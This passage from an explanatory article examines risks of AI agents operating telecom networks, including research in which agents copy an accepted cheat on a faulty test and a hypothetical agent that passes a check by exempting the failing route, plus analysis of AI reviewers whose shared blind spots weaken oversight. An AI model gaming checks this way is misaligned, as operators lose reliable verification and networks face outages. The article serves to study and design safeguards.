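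The results also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Cheating was also less common when a new agent took over. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again in the same conversation. Among new agents given only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not much above the 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

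Something similar could happen when agents manage networks. After making a change, an agent might pass a check by exempting the failing route from that check, and other agents might then find this in the log of approved changes and do the same. However, all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The people who caused the outages at Rogers and KT were not cheating, and Vaid did not test whether honest mistakes spread.

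Honest mistakes might spread, since one of Vaid's explanations is that agents get a working method from the record. People also reuse old methods, as Nokia's engineers did when they selected a 2022 procedure for the Optus upgrade. Operators who test one agent alone may greatly underestimate how often a group of agents will break a rule.

### A reviewer with the same blind spots

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1% of its changes. If an independent reviewer misses 5% of those errors, harmful errors get through in 0.05% of changes, or one in 2,000. If the reviewer shares half the agent's blind spots, it misses about 50% of the errors, and they get through in about 0.5% of changes, or one in 200.

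More exactly, if the reviewer shares a fraction s of the agent's blind spots and misses a fraction m of the other errors, the share of errors it misses is

s + (1 − s) × m

| Reviewer | Errors missed | Harmful changes let through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| Independent, misses 5% | 5% | 50 |
| Shares half the blind spots, misses 5% of the rest | 52.5% | 525 |
| Shares half, misses only 1% of the rest | 50.5% | 505 |
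| Two reviewers, both with the same half | about 50% | 501 |
| Shares a tenth, misses 5% of the rest | 14.5% | 145 |

When half the blind spots are shared, making the reviewer more careful or adding a second reviewer of the same kind barely helps. The fraction shared, s, plays much the same role as β does for a pair of machines.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured something close to s. They asked AI judges to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, one judge would repeat about 60% of another's errors, which is slightly worse than the reviewer in the example.

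Their study also estimates how many independent judges a group is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The correlation among the three judges was 0.56, so together they provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

AI judges can also be biased towards models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models and found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's score and its similarity to the judge. The correlation was weaker but remained after they controlled for the models' accuracy. In one example, a judge from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model a higher score than a more accurate model from the Llama family.

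These judges relied only on their own knowledge. A reviewer of network changes could also run each change in a simulator, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the reviewer already believed. The experiments therefore probably overstate the blind spots of a reviewer with a simulator, but they are reason to worry about one that only reads the proposed change.

The checks may also develop more slowly than the agents. Bilal and colleagues reviewed research on AI in network and computer operations and found fairly strong evidence for systems that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for systems that change a configuration or act in a closed loop. An operator that lets an agent make changes because it diagnoses faults well is relying on evidence about a different task.

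### How much an agent may change

Operators decide how much authority an agent has, so they can in principle prevent one agent's error from causing a national failure. In the experiment by Bracciale and colleagues, for example, the network's design limited the damage an agent could do, whichever interface it used. Operators can also confine each agent to one region.

Confining each agent to one region offers only partial protection, because one router was enough to stop KT's national network. If an operator sends the same instruction to 20 regional agents on the same night, all 20 may make the same mistake in their own regions. Starting them on different nights takes little effort and gives engineers a chance to stop the remaining agents after the first failure.

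Permissions may also be wider than anyone intended, as Amazon said they were in the Kiro case. Large repairs give operators another reason to grant wide permissions, because an agent confined to one region could not have reset the routers that Optus lost across Australia in 2023. For such repairs, an operator could grant an agent national authority for a few hours, with a person's approval, and have it expire automatically.

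Bilal and colleagues recommend writing down such limits for each level of autonomy. The document would list the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it can't bypass and a budget for its actions, such as a maximum number of changes per hour. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) advises testing a change in a digital copy of the system or on a small part of it first. It also suggests requiring a person's approval for steps such as restarting core functions.

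### The case for agents

People started several of the worst outages, including those at Rogers, AT&T and KT. Some of their reasons, such as the dislike of night work at KT, would not apply to software.

People's mistakes are correlated too, as when the three reviewers missed the same step before the Optus firewall upgrade. Engineers learn from the same manuals and copy one another's scripts, so comparing agents with people whose mistakes are perfectly independent would be unfair.

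Agents could also test far more changes than people can. If an agent can build a test in minutes, as Cisco and Swisscom hope, the operator has less reason to skip testing changes that look safe, as Rogers did. An agent could review old decisions whenever the network changes. At Telstra, an agent that compared the time server's live settings with the supplier's warnings might have noticed the danger months before the outage.

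Faster detection would have helped most in slow failures, such as the 14 hours of failed emergency calls at Optus in 2025. The failures at AT&T and KT spread nationwide so quickly that an agent would have had to act almost instantly to prevent them, though it might still have shortened the outages.

Fixed limits apply to agents as well. A router with a cap on routes rejects any excess, regardless of who or what sent it. This holds only if the agent can't raise the cap, so the operator has to keep permission to change limits separate from permission to change routes.

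Engineers can fix a flaw in every copy of an agent by correcting its instructions once, whereas they would have to retrain people one by one. But a bad correction would also reach every copy, so an operator should roll out changes to its agents in stages, as it does with changes to its routers.

Whether these advantages are enough depends on how often the agent makes harmful errors, how many of them its reviewer misses, and how many changes it makes. Suppose people make a harmful error in 1% of changes and independent reviewers miss 5% of those errors, so 0.05% of changes cause harm. If an agent's reviewer misses 50%, the agent needs an error rate of 0.1% to do as well. If it also makes ten times as many changes, it needs a rate of 0.01% to keep the number of harmful changes the same.

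Human reviewers may miss far more than 5% of errors. If they miss 30%, an agent making the same number of changes would match them with an error rate of 0.6%. Operators rarely publish how many errors their reviewers miss, so this comparison can't yet settle the question. The case for agents is strongest for repetitive work with a reliable automatic test, where they can make few errors and engineers can measure the rate.

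### What diversity would gain and cost

One remedy for shared blind spots is to use different models. Ron and colleagues tested this idea by forming every possible group of three from their 48 programs and letting each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which the other two in a group could usually outvote. But the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

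*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible with independent failures when the programs came from different models, but only 27% when they came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference. The programs also shared more failures on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program had to handle. That is discouraging for networks, since an unusually large number of routes caused the outages at Rogers and Optus.

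Mixing models can also reduce performance by adding worse ones. In the same study, the most reliable pair of models reached 97%, while the better model in that pair reached 98% alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a larger loss. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often didn't select it.

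Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They paired programs from different models, programming languages and human authors, and found that some pairs were considerably more reliable than single programs. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. To get the same benefit for a network change, an operator would need a way to tell which of two different configurations is right. The operator could instead stop and ask an engineer whenever the configurations differ.

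The drawback of that rule is that it also stops good changes. Figures from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many it would stop if a second judge checked the work of a leading model. The smaller models in their study, which anyone can download, were right only about two thirds of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models.

| Second judge | Repeats the first judge's errors | Objects when the first judge is right |
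|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | about 60% | about 4% |
| Smaller open model | about 45% | about 33% |
| Equally accurate and independent (hypothetical) | 8% | 8% |

The smaller model catches somewhat more of the errors, but it would send a third of the good decisions to an engineer. Engineers who saw so many false alarms would probably start approving changes without reading them. An operator needs a second model that is both accurate and different from the first, and the only way to find one is to test candidates on the operator's own past changes.

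Separate controllers with different models could limit how far a mistake spreads. Suppose the better model has a 1% chance of getting a national change wrong, the weaker one has a 2% chance, and the weaker one also fails in half the cases where the better one does. If the better model controls the whole country, the chance of a national outage is 1%. If each model controls half, the chance of a national outage falls to 0.5%, but there is a 2% chance that only one half fails. The split is worthwhile only if an outage in half the country does less than a quarter of the harm of a national one. The operator also has to maintain and test two systems.

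Adding a simple check that does not use a language model helps more than adding a second AI reviewer. The reviewer that shares half the agent's blind spots lets through 525 harmful changes per 100,000. A second reviewer with the same blind spots reduces this only to 501. A simple check that misses 20% of errors, regardless of whether the reviewer caught them, reduces it to 105. The check could be a cap on routes, or a program that calculates where traffic will go after the change.

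People have to write the rules for such checks and keep them up to date, and the checks catch only the kinds of failure those people thought of. They can also block good changes, and a badly chosen limit can itself cause an outage, as at Optus in 2023. If the agent writes the rules as well, it could put the same misunderstanding of the network into both a change and its test, as happened with CrowdStrike's rule and validator.
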